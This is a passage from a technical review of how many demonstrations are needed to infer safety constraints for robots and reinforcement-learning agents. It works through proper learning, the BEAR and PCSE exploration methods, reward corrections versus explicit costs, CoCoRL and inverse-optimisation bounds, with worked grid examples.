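The closure is often not a candidate. On the 100-cell grid, it is the set of visited cells, whereas every candidate permits all the cells except one. This is a problem if the user needs a rule of the assumed form, for instance because a planner accepts only such rules. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always outputs a member of the class.

Ben-David and colleagues give a small example in which proper learning is impossible. The example has three points, 0, 1 and 2. One candidate permits 0 and 1, and the other permits 0 and 2. The expert visits only 0. The closure contains just 0, which is safe under both candidates. A proper learner has to guess which of the other two points is permitted, and more visits to 0 cannot help. If half the test cases are at the forbidden point, a wrong guess means an error of 50 per cent.

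Proper learning from permitted points is provably possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and a property called uniform exterior separability. This property requires that for every tolerance $\eta$ there is a fixed number $M$ such that, for any sample, the learner can list $M$ surviving candidates of which at most a share $\eta$ permit any given point outside the closure. If the learner picks from this list at random, it wrongly permits any particular forbidden point with probability at most $\eta$.

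Suppose a robot may use only room 1, only room 2, or rooms 1 and 2 plus exactly one other room, with no limit on the number of possible other rooms. If the expert has used rooms 1 and 2, the closure contains just those two rooms, which is not a candidate. The learner can pick one of 1,000 possible other rooms at random and add it. Each forbidden room then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly permitted, so the average error is tiny. This example refutes Natarajan's conjecture that proper learning requires every closure to be in the class even when small errors are acceptable.

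Picking a random room is a less reassuring way to choose a safety constraint than the theorem suggests. The learner's rule almost certainly permits one room that is off limits, and the error is small only because the test cases rarely involve that room. A planner that uses the rule to search for reward may go straight to it. The closure doesn't have this weakness, so a proper learner gives up safety to get a rule of the right form.

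The 100-cell class lacks the property. While several cells are unvisited, each candidate consistent with the data forbids only one of them and permits the rest, so no list can keep the share low. A learner that must name the forbidden cell is not guaranteed to succeed at any sample size, because the expert may never visit some of the safe cells.

### Adding unmarked data

Lee and colleagues escape the classical limits by giving the learner a second set of points, which nobody has marked as permitted or forbidden. These come from a reference distribution $D$. The learner's accuracy is measured on another distribution, $D^*$, which includes forbidden points, and the two must satisfy

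$$D^*(A) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\, D(A)^{1/q}$$

for every region $A$, with known constants $\sigma$ between zero and one and $q \ge 1$. A region that the reference data rarely reach must therefore be rare in the test cases too. If half the reference points come from $D^*$ and the rest are irrelevant, the condition holds with $\sigma = 1/2$ and $q = 1$.

Under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable, half-planes included. The number of points needed from each source is of order

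$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{(\epsilon\sigma)^{2q}},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. For half-planes with $\sigma = 1/2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 2,400 if we ignore constants. With $q = 2$, it would be 960,000, so a poor match between the two distributions can cost far more than a richer class.

The method searches for a candidate that permits nearly all the expert's points and as few of the reference points as possible. It then discards the reference points that this candidate forbids and repeats the search on the rest. After about $1/(\sigma\epsilon)^q$ rounds (20 in the example with $q = 1$), it outputs the intersection of the candidates it found.

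The learner still has to output an intersection of candidates. Suppose the constraint permits either every position on a line from $-1$ upward or every position up to 1. In the first case the test points are spread evenly from $-2$ to 1, and in the second from $-1$ to 2. The permitted points are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1 in both cases, so the learner cannot tell the cases apart, even with reference points from the whole range between $-2$ and 2. If it chooses the wrong candidate, it misclassifies a third of the test points. The intersection of the two candidates permits only the positions between $-1$ and 1, and it classifies every test point correctly in both cases.

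In robotics, a simulator that generates random states could supply the reference points. The expert's recordings could not, because they contain none of the forbidden points that appear in the test cases. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for the closure, since the learner's permitted error $\epsilon$ may fall on forbidden points. On the 100-cell grid, if the test visits are spread evenly over all the cells, a learner that names a cell at random is wrong about at most two cells, so its error is at most 2 per cent even though it has no data and does not know which cell is off limits.

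### Trajectories are not independent points

All these theorems, like the elimination bound, assume independent draws from one distribution, but the steps of a trajectory are not drawn that way. If the expert on the 100-cell grid spends ten steps in each cell before moving to another at random, the 513 visits take about 5,130 steps.

One remedy is to base the calculation on one randomly chosen step from each independent trajectory, so that the sample size is the number of trajectories instead of the number of steps. The learner can still use the other steps to form the closure, because extra permitted points can only enlarge it and never make it unsafe.

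This guarantees that most steps will fall inside the closure, but a whole trajectory may still leave it. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of falling outside, most 100-step trajectories could leave the closure. For boxes, we can solve this by treating each trajectory as a single sample and making each strip wide enough that a share $\epsilon/4$ of trajectories enter it. By the same calculation as before, 176 trajectories are enough to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 90 per cent of new ones stay entirely inside.

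New behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the old, and a change of task breaks this assumption. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, learned permitted regions from simulated robots without using the reward. The features were 20 numbers covering acceleration, velocity and 16 distance readings. A decision tree enclosed the experts' data in several boxes and treated everything outside them as forbidden.

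In theory, several boxes are much harder to learn than one. Two boxes with a narrow gap between them can exclude any single point in a row while containing the rest, so the intersection closure has infinite VC dimension. The L-shaped region in Baert and colleagues' illustration is not convex, although they describe the union of boxes as convex, a property that would support a safety guarantee. Their method must place the gaps using the density of the data and a limit on the depth of the tree.

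They tested the learned constraints on two tasks, reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal, both with hazards to avoid. These are the results for the simpler of their two robots, averaged over ten runs:

| Constraint learned from | Used for | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Reaching | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Reaching | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reaching | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

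The constraint from the pushing task was too strict for reaching, so the robot was safer but achieved almost nothing. A closure can fail this way when the new task needs behaviour that the old experts never showed. The constraint from the reaching task was too lenient for pushing and doubled the cost. A true closure could not be too lenient if the class contained the real constraint and the experts never broke it. The demonstrations did not meet the second condition, because the policies that produced them also incurred costs. The pushing experts were also poor at their task, so their constraint may be strict partly because they managed to do so little.

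Baert and colleagues use the reward later, to simplify the rules. They train an agent to seek reward under the learned constraint, then drop the rules it rarely tries to break. In their two-dimensional example, this reduces the constraint from six conditions to one, which covers the area a reward-seeking agent would otherwise cross. The other five forbid places where the agent has little to gain, so the experts' absence from those places was not good evidence that they were off limits.

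## How many samples are needed when every state and action can have its own cost?

The most general constraint in a finite environment is a table that gives every action in every state its own cost. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $k$ possible cost levels, there are $k^{SA}$ such tables, and the logarithm of this count is $SA\log k$. The nine-cell grid with four moves has 36 entries, so there are about 69 billion possible tables with two cost levels and $10^{36}$ with ten. At a tolerance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the Hoeffding bound for finite lists gives a sample size of 1,433 tasks for two levels, 4,330 for ten and 12,619 for a thousand. The bound grows slowly with the number of levels but almost in proportion to the number of entries.

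If a cost can be any real number, there are infinitely many possible cost tables, but each has only $SA$ entries. In the bounds that Yue and colleagues prove, the number of environment samples needed grows with $SA$ because the learner has to find out where each action leads from each state, rather than because it has $SA$ costs to fill in. The number of cost levels doesn't appear in the bounds. A learner that already knew the dynamics and the expert's policy could calculate which tables fit without taking any samples, however many tables there were.

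The same factor appears when the learner observes the costs directly and only has to find a good policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies this case. For tasks of $H$ steps and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples if small constraint violations are acceptable, which is also the least that any method needs.

### The feasible cost set

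Yue and colleagues aim to recover the whole feasible cost set rather than one table from it. To describe the set, let $Q^c(s,a)$ be the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert from then on, and let $V^c(s)$ be the cost of following the expert from the start. The reward advantage $A^r(s,a)$ is the corresponding difference for rewards: the extra reward from taking $a$ once before following the expert. A table is in the set if it meets three conditions:

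| Does the expert take $a$ in $s$? | Reward advantage | Condition on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | $Q^c(s,a) = V^c(s)$ |
| No | Positive | $Q^c(s,a) > V^c(s)$ |
| No | Zero or negative | $Q^c(s,a) \le V^c(s)$ |

The second condition matters most. If an action brought more reward and the expert had some of its cost allowance left, it could do better by occasionally taking that action. An optimal expert who never takes it must therefore have used up the allowance, and the action must cost more than what the expert does instead. The third condition keeps the constraint small, because no extra cost is needed to explain why the expert avoids an action that brings no extra reward.

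Suppose the expert on the nine-cell grid earns one point for entering F, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The permitted route from D takes four steps and is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$, while moving right into E would be worth 0.9. That move has an advantage of 0.171, so it must have a cost. But from B, the routes through C and E both take two steps, so moving down into E has an advantage of zero and, under the third condition, no cost. The same is true of moving up into E from H.

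Every table in the set therefore assigns a cost only to entering E from D. The set excludes the true rule, which forbids entering E from any state. The size of a cost can remain undetermined, but when it is unclear whether a move is forbidden, the third condition permits it. In a 2025 conference poster, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a path with the same reward as the expert's may or may not break the constraint.

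We can also write the set as a formula:

$$c = A^r\zeta + (E-\gamma P)V^c .$$

Here $\zeta$ is a table of non-negative numbers, $P$ averages over the possible next states, and $E$ copies each state's value to all its actions. The second term is cost shaping, which is zero for a hard constraint. The cost of moving from D into E is then $0.171\,\zeta$, which can be any positive amount up to the maximum.

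The derivation requires either a hard constraint or a soft one with an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. It therefore doesn't apply to the earlier example of an expert who crosses E in one run out of ten. When an expert randomises, the learner knows only the average cost of the expert's actions, not the cost of each one.

### How errors in the estimates become errors in the costs

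The learner has to estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy. At each step, it records the next state and the action the expert would take in the current state. It uses the observed frequencies as its estimates, $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi^E$.

The second part of that record is a strong assumption. A recording of the trip from D to F shows the expert's choices in D, A, B and C, but not in G. A learner that enters G must still be able to observe what the expert would do there. This is more like having an expert available to consult during learning than having a collection of demonstrations.

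To find the error in the costs, Yue and colleagues put the estimates into the formula while leaving $\zeta$ and $V^c$ unchanged. For every cost $c$ in the true set, this gives a cost $\hat c$ in the estimated set with

$$|c-\hat c| \le \gamma\,\big|(P-\hat P)V^c\big| + \big|A^r-\hat A^r\big|\,\zeta .$$

The first term is zero for a hard constraint, so all the error then comes from the reward advantage. That error has two sources of its own:

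$$\big|A^r-\hat A^r\big| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big|(\hat P-P)\hat V^r\big| + \frac{\gamma(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}\big|(\pi^E-\hat\pi^E)PV^r\big| .$$

$V^r$ and $\hat V^r$ are the true and estimated reward values of following the expert. Both terms are divided by $1-\gamma$ because a small mistake about one step affects every later step.

Hoeffding's inequality then bounds each estimation error after $N$ visits to a state-action pair. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and costs at most $C_{\max}$, the result is

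$$|c-\hat c| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{2N}}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\gamma C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{(3+\gamma)R_{\max}}{A_{\min}} + 1-\gamma\right),$$

where $\ell$ is a logarithmic term and $A_{\min}$ is the smallest reward advantage, ignoring signs and zeros. It enters because $\zeta$ is a cost divided by an advantage. If the advantage is tiny, even a slight error in it changes the cost a great deal.

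### BEAR and what its bound means

The first exploration method, Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction (BEAR), uses this error bound as the reward for each state-action pair. The learner plans a policy that maximizes the total reward, which leads it to the pairs with the largest error bounds. It follows that policy for a while, updates its estimates and plans again.

The learner stops when every cost in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa, such that their expected totals differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Costs add up along a trajectory, which contributes another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the error. Apart from a lower limit on $\sigma$ that rarely matters, the number of samples is at most of order

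$$\frac{\sigma^2 SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Because $\sigma$ already contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the bound grows with the sixth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Doubling the number of cells doubles the bound, and halving the smallest advantage roughly quadruples it. The smallest advantage has much the same role here as the separation has for a finite list. A forbidden shortcut that would save the expert almost nothing is hard to distinguish from a harmless detour.

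On the nine-cell grid, the smallest advantage is 0.0729, the loss from bumping into the left edge at D and wasting a step. With $C_{\max} = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an error of up to a tenth of the largest possible total cost, the formula gives about 2.5 trillion samples for the 36 state-action pairs. If the learner knew that the moves and the expert's choices never varied, 36 samples would be enough.

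Bumping into a wall is unrelated to the constraint, and under a hard constraint $\zeta$ is zero wherever the advantage is negative. Using the smallest positive advantage, 0.171, would therefore remove part of this excess, making the bound about five and a half times smaller.

Exact ties are a more serious problem, and the 2024 version of the paper doesn't exclude them. If two corridors lead to the goal equally often and the expert always takes the first, the learner's estimates will make the second look slightly better roughly half the time. The second condition then requires the second corridor to have a cost, so the estimated set includes tables that assign it the maximum cost. Every table in the true set assigns it zero cost, so the two sets stay far apart however many samples the learner takes. The learner could treat very small advantages as zero, but it would then miss real constraints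 that reduce the expert's reward only slightly.

The bound also leaves out the steps needed to reach rare states, because BEAR's proof counts only the visits that each state-action pair needs. If the learner reaches a pair in only one attempt in a million, it needs about a million attempts for each visit. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner that has to move through the environment can't be held to the same accuracy everywhere, because some states may be almost unreachable.

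Yue and colleagues also analyse a learner that has a simulator able to start from any state and samples every state-action pair equally often. Its bound on the number of samples is of the same order as BEAR's, so the theory doesn't show that BEAR needs fewer samples than uniform sampling. BEAR does have the practical advantage of not needing such a simulator.

### PCSE

BEAR uses samples on state-action pairs that no sensible policy would visit. The second method, Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE), explores only with policies that could still be optimal. The estimated cost of such a policy may exceed the lowest estimate by at most the cost limit plus four times the current error, and its estimated reward must compare well with the best policy found so far. As the estimates improve, the learner can rule out more policies.

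Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's and

$$\frac{\sigma^2(6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b)^2\,SA}{\big(\min A^{c}\big)^2\,\varepsilon_K^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_K$ is the final error, $\varepsilon_{K-1}$ is the error one round earlier, $b$ is the cost limit, and $A^{c}$ is how much more an action costs than the cheapest alternative. A tighter limit and larger differences in cost should both make the constraint easier to infer. As printed in the 2024 version, however, the minimum covers all actions, including the cheapest one, whose difference is zero. The second expression is then infinite, and PCSE's bound is no better than BEAR's. Leaving out the cheapest actions is presumably what was intended, but the proof would need a separate argument for them. The case that PCSE saves samples therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

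### The grid worlds and the maze

Yue and colleagues tested the methods on four seven-by-seven grids with eight moves. Each grid has 392 state-action pairs, so even with two cost levels there are about $10^{118}$ tables. One move in twenty went in a random direction. They compared BEAR and PCSE with four other ways of exploring:

- choosing moves at random;
- mostly taking the best-looking move, with occasional random ones (epsilon-greedy);
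- keeping the choice of moves as varied as possible (maximum entropy);
- favouring moves whose value might be high (upper confidence bound).

Over five random seeds, all six eventually reached similar rewards and costs, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. This supports ignoring implausible policies. The experiment doesn't test how the number of samples grows with $SA$, because all four grids were the same size.

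The learned constraints matched the true ones less well. Yue and colleagues used an overlap score that runs from $-1$ to 1, and in two of the four grids it levelled off below 1. The learner found the forbidden cells that would have given the expert a shortcut, but not those that made no difference to the expert's best route. This follows from the third condition, and more samples wouldn't have helped.

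Another experiment tested PCSE in a 5 m by 5 m maze, where a ball moves continuously and one square is off limits. The ball's position and velocity can take infinitely many values, so the learner uses a density estimate instead of counting visits to each state. The experiment shows that PCSE can run outside a grid, but the tabular bounds don't apply there.

### Folding the constraint into the reward

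Methods that learn an explicit cost usually run three nested searches: one for the cost, one for its weight relative to the reward, and one for the best policy. A simpler approach multiplies the cost by its weight and treats the product as a correction to the reward. The learner then looks for a correction $\Delta$ that makes the expert's policy optimal for $r+\Delta$, with no separate constraint.

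Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches under uniform sampling. A correction only has to ensure that no other action beats the expert's. The learner doesn't need to decide whether an action the expert avoids would have earned more reward, so it doesn't need the reward advantage. These are the two bounds, without their constants and logarithms:

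| What the learner infers | Samples |
|---|---|
| A reward correction | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ |
| An explicit cost | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\big)$ |

Ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The constants widen the gap because only the second bound contains the smallest reward advantage. On the nine-cell grid, the full bounds differ by a factor of about 175,000.

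The drawback of a correction is that a larger reward can outweigh it. In one of their examples, a robot has to travel from the bottom-left corner to the top-left corner of a grid two cells wide and five high. The goal is worth 10, the cell halfway up the left side is forbidden, and $\gamma = 0.7$. The expert turns right just below the forbidden cell and goes round it. A correction of $-3$ for entering that cell is enough to explain the detour, since going straight on is then worth 1.9 and turning right 2.401.

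In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves sometimes go astray. Going straight on is worth 6.8 and turning right 4.046, so the robot drives through the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward would have led it through the cell even if moves never went astray, because turning right would still be worth only 4.802. A learner that had inferred a hard constraint would go around the cell, since no reward makes up for breaking the constraint.

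A correction of $-100$ would have explained the expert's behavior just as well and kept the robot safe. The robot therefore failed because the penalty was too small, not because a correction was used. But the demonstrations show only that the penalty must be larger than about 2.5, not how large it should be for a different task.

The guarantee for explicit costs also has limits. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent from making a forbidden move if that move would bring extra reward in both the old and new environments. On the nine-cell grid, a learner trained on trips to F assigns a cost to entering E from D but not from B. If its next task is to go from B to H, its cost table allows the shortest route, which goes straight through E. Soft constraints have no such guarantee, although an explicit cost still works better than a correction when the reward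 changes.

A transferred cost can also be too strict and waste reward. If the true constraint stays the same and the policies keep exploring, the lost reward is provably small as long as the cost works well with the new reward under the old dynamics and the new dynamics are similar to the old. The measure of similarity is the largest angle between the shaping terms that the two sets of dynamics allow.

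Their own experiments used four grid worlds. The corrections converged faster in the original environments, which is consistent with the bounds. The new environments had twice as many random moves and rewards of 2, 7, 7 and 15 instead of 1. In these, the corrections led to unsafe policies, while the explicit costs led to safe ones that earned about as much as the expert. Raising the reward is the change most likely to make a fixed penalty fail, so the results show that corrections can produce unsafe policies in a new environment, but not how often this would happen after milder changes.

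### Is the difference in samples real?

Both bounds are upper bounds, so a better analysis might lower the bound for explicit costs to match the one for the correction. Proving that explicit costs need more data would require a lower bound for them. Yue and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work, and no one appears to have published one for the feasible cost set.

For rewards there is one. Metelli and colleagues study a learner that wants every reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour, in tasks of $H$ steps whose dynamics may change from step to step. They prove that any method needs at least on the order of

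$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta + S\right)$$

samples on the hardest problems, even when it can sample any state and already knows the expert's policy. Uniform sampling achieves this up to logarithmic factors. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), which reviews this line of work, describes it as the first such bound for the whole set.

The extra $S$ comes from a counting argument. In the hardest problems, each action the expert avoids makes some next states slightly more likely and others slightly less. There are about $2^S$ such patterns, and each leads to a noticeably different set of rewards. By Fano's inequality, the learner has to gather about $S$ bits for every state-action pair. The sample requirement here therefore grows with the logarithm of the size of the class of possible dynamics.

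Earlier upper bounds grew only with $SA$ because they compared the estimated set with a single reference reward. Metelli and colleagues note that this is easier than recovering the whole set. A learner can estimate how the dynamics affect one value function without knowing the full distribution of next states, but the set contains many rewards, whose value functions depend on different features of that distribution.

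This casts doubt on the saving from reward corrections. A correction is the corrected reward minus a reward the learner already knows, so recovering every correction is as hard as recovering every reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues aim to recover the whole set, yet their bound has no extra $S$. If the lower bound carries over from fixed-length tasks to discounted ones, their bound is too low. On a 49-cell grid with $\delta = 0.01$, adding $S$ raises the term in brackets from 4.6 to 53.6, which would cancel a factor of almost twelve out of the hundred.

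Hard constraints may not need the extra $S$, because their costs depend on the dynamics only through the value of one known reward. With soft constraints, $V^c$ differs from one cost table to another, and the argument for rewards suggests that a learner would need the extra samples to find all the tables.

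## How much data does assuming a shape for the constraint save?

A cost table has more unknowns the more states there are. Assuming a shape breaks that link. If the permitted region is an upright box in a space of six measurements, twelve numbers describe it, however finely we divide the space. Other shapes need more numbers or fewer:

| Permitted region | Unknown numbers in $n$ dimensions | For $n = 6$ |
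|---|---|---|
| One side of a threshold on a known measurement | 1 | 1 |
| Half-space (one side of a flat boundary) | $n$ | 6 |
| Upright box | $2n$ | 12 |
| Polytope (convex region with flat faces), 20 faces | $20n$ | 120 |
| Any convex set | no limit | no limit |
| Any set of grid cells, ten per dimension | $10^n$ | 1,000,000 |

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

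Assuming a shape saves data because the learner can use each observation to draw conclusions about places the expert never went. In one experiment by Chou and colleagues, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips wherever the slope reaches 0.05. They divided the range of slopes, rather than the map, into 30 intervals and recovered the threshold exactly from one demonstration. Any set of intervals could still be the constraint, so there were about a billion candidates. A learner that also knew the rule was a threshold would need only the steepest slope the expert used and a route the expert would otherwise have preferred, whose steepest part was only slightly steeper.

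### Searching for a forbidden set

For each demonstration, the method behind that experiment samples the ignored shortcuts, which are trajectories that have the same start and goal, obey the known dynamics and have a lower cost than the demonstration. The sampler, called hit-and-run, begins at one such trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance without leaving the set of such trajectories, and repeats. If the expert is optimal, every trajectory the sampler finds must break the unknown constraint.

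An integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers, then looks for a forbidden set that fits. Each cell $z$ gets a variable $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if not. The conditions are

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1,$$

with one equation per demonstration and one inequality per cheaper trajectory. Every solution is a surviving candidate. To find out whether a cell is certainly forbidden, the method declares it safe and solves the program again. If there is no solution, all surviving candidates forbid that cell. With $G$ cells, this takes at most $G$ programs, whereas listing the candidates could mean going through $2^G$ of them.

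Demonstrations can prove only the outer shell of the forbidden region off limits, and sometimes only part of that shell. If the expert minimises path length, for example, cells along a long straight edge stay in doubt, because no shorter path passes through just one of them. The method also relies on a grid, which Chou and colleagues call its largest shortcoming. With ten cells per dimension, a six-dimensional grid needs a million variables.

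### Parameters instead of cells

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaced the cells with a vector of parameters $\theta$, such as the positions of a box's sides. The program now looks for a $\theta$ that permits every demonstrated point and forbids at least one point on each cheaper trajectory. A point is certainly forbidden if every such $\theta$ forbids it, and certainly safe if every such $\theta$ permits it.

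This removes part of the earlier limit. If the forbidden region is a box, evidence about the shell is enough to determine the interior, as it was for the solid ten-by-ten block.

In one of the experiments, a robot arm had to keep its hand inside a six-dimensional box of positions and angles, and seven demonstrations were enough to recover the box almost exactly. In another, a quadrotor had to keep three rotation speeds within limits, and two demonstrations were enough. A neural network trained on the same demonstrations and sampled trajectories was less accurate on both tasks.

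These counts depend on the choice of demonstrations, though. A three-dimensional box has six sides, so two demonstrations can reveal it only if each presses against several sides, and Chou and colleagues selected demonstrations that were informative about the constraint. They also tested a U-shaped obstacle made of three boxes with both selected and random demonstrations. Six selected demonstrations recovered the U exactly. With demonstrations between 35 random pairs of start and goal, the learner found less of the forbidden region and its estimate differed from the true shape, because many trips never came near the obstacle. The number of parameters indicates how few demonstrations could be enough, but the number of random demonstrations needed still depends on the separation.

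If the number of boxes is unknown, the method adds boxes until some arrangement fits the demonstrations. If the learner allows more boxes than it needs, its conclusions are still true, but it can draw fewer of them. If it allows too few, it has assumed the wrong shape and may forbid safe points or permit forbidden ones. Demonstrations can show that the learner has too few boxes but never that it has enough, because part of the obstacle may lie where no expert has had to avoid it.

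### Convexity when the rewards are unknown

Both methods need to know what the expert was trying to achieve. The method of Lindner and colleagues, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does without the reward by assuming more about the constraint. It describes each step by $d$ features, numbers between 0 and 1, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of them. A policy $\pi$ then reduces to its expected discounted feature totals $f(\pi)$, and each constraint becomes

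$$\phi \cdot f(\pi) \le \xi$$

for unknown weights $\phi$ and an unknown limit $\xi$. This is a half-space, and several constraints together form a polytope.

Suppose one safe driver's totals are 2 for speeding and 6 for following too closely, and another's are 6 and 2. Both points satisfy every constraint, so every point on the line between them does too. A policy with totals of 4 and 4 is therefore safe, whatever the weights and limits are. For the same reason, any policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated totals is safe. CoCoRL uses the faces of the hull as constraints and looks for the best policy that satisfies them. This guarantee of safety requires the demonstrators to be safe, but they don't have to perform well.

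They do have to be good for the hull to grow to its full size. If an expert's reward is also a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the true safe set is optimal for it. A learner with a new reward loses nothing if an earlier expert has already gone to the corner that is best for that reward. Let $p_v$ be the probability that a random reward favours corner $v$. After $k$ experts, the chance that a new reward favours an unseen corner is

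$$\sum_v p_v (1-p_v)^k .$$

Lindner and colleagues' Theorem 3 keeps the chance of any loss below $\delta$ with

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/N_v)}{\ln(1-\delta/N_v)}$$

experts, where $N_v$ is the number of corners. For a ten-dimensional box, which has 1,024 corners, and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 203,000. The bound is loose. No term in the sum can exceed $1/(ek)$, so $N_v/(e\delta)$ experts are enough, or 7,535 in this case.

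Either way, the number of experts grows at least in proportion to the number of corners, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. A polytope with $F$ faces in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $F^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ corners. With 10 features and 20 faces the maximum is 4,004, and with 20 features and 40 faces it is about 40 million. $F$ includes the faces that come from the dynamics, because no policy can reach some combinations of totals. Even a single constraint can therefore leave a safe set with many corners.

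Knowing the exact shape of the safe set would save much more data than knowing only that the set is convex. Suppose the set is a ten-dimensional box and each expert goes to a random corner. A learner that assumes a box needs to see only the highest and lowest values in each dimension, and there is a more than 95 per cent chance that nine experts will show it all of them. CoCoRL would need 3,067 experts to bring the chance that a new reward is highest at an unseen corner below 5 per cent. It might lose very little reward by missing that corner, though, because a mixture of nearby corners can be almost as good.

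A second theorem covers noisy experts, but its bound grows with $e^{\beta d/(1-\gamma)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means less noise. With $\beta = 1$, ten features and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is more than $10^{43}$ experts. When policies form a continuum, such experts almost never land exactly on a corner. Their loss can therefore shrink towards zero but should not be expected to reach it after finitely many demonstrations, although the theorem states that it does.

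The learner also has to estimate each expert's totals from recordings. The printed requirement for keeping the excess cost below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $d/(1-\gamma)$, but the proof omits a square when it applies McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's. With the square restored, and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the number of recordings per expert is

$$\frac{\ln(mk/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

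for $m$ constraints and $k$ experts. The number of features drops out. With one constraint, 100 experts, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total cost, this comes to 381 recordings per expert. High dimension therefore makes it expensive to find all the corners, but not to measure each one.

### Is mixing old behaviour enough?

Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only mix behaviour it has already seen. One reply is that no larger set of policies can be guaranteed safe when the rewards are unknown.

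Another is that CoCoRL mixes feature totals rather than recorded actions. In the example with two drivers, the policy with totals of 4 and 4 could take a road that neither driver used. Lindner and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where the demonstrators only turned left or right at a junction and the learner had to go straight on. CoCoRL produced safe policies that earned a good reward, while a baseline that could only replay the best demonstrated policy did much worse. In their main driving tests, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn good rewards. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction, which counted as safe but earned no reward.

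The guarantee can also hold when the dynamics change, as long as the true constraint is still the same limit on the same features. In ten-by-ten grid worlds, one in five moves was random for the experts, and none were random for the learner. CoCoRL stayed safe after this change, but replaying the old policies did not. Under the new dynamics, however, there may be no policy inside the old hull.

The objection does hold when the experts' rewards are known. CoCoRL cannot learn from the shortcuts that the experts didn't take, so it would be a poor choice in that case.

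### An error of order d/T

Inverse optimisation is a related problem for which we know precisely how the error depends on the number of parameters. A learner watches an expert solve optimisation problems and infers an unknown part of them. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (Fatemi, Maskan et al., 2026) studies the case where the objective is unknown and the permitted actions are known, which is the reverse of constraint inference. In each situation $s$, the expert picks the permitted action $a$ with the highest score $\theta\cdot\psi(s,a)$. The learner knows the features $\psi$ and has to find the $d$ weights in $\theta$.

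After $T$ demonstrations, the learner's average probability of failing to rank the expert's next action among the best is at most $d/(T+1)$, where $d$ is the dimension of the weight vectors. Each demonstration is consistent with a convex set of weight vectors, those that score the expert's action at least as high as every alternative. From the vectors that fit all the demonstrations, the learner picks the one that minimises some fixed convex function. At most $d$ of the demonstrations determine this choice, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Suppose we hold back one of $T+1$ demonstrations at random. It is one of the determining ones with probability at most $d/(T+1)$. Otherwise, the learner chooses the same weights from the remaining $T$, and those weights fit the demonstration we held back.

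Fatemi and colleagues prove a version that holds with probability at least $1-\beta$, in which the error is at most

$$\frac{2}{T}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

For an error of 10 per cent and $\beta = 0.05$, that means 260 demonstrations with 10 weights and 460 with 20. The paper also proves that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from constants. It constructs a single problem that is hard for every learner in a restricted family at every sample size. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 weights, the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/T$.

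The bound applies directly to constraints when the expert maximises a known reward minus a penalty that is a weighted sum of $d$ features, because the penalty is then an unknown part of the objective. However, the learner gets a reward correction, which can fail when the reward changes, as in the grid worlds described earlier.

The leave-one-out argument also works for a permitted region that is an upright box. At most $2n$ trajectories determine the smallest box around the $T$ demonstrations, so a new trajectory goes outside it with an average probability of at most $2n/(T+1)$. In six dimensions, 119 random demonstrations reduce this bound to 10 per cent. With seven random demonstrations, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, which suggests how much the robot-arm experiment gained from using selected ones.

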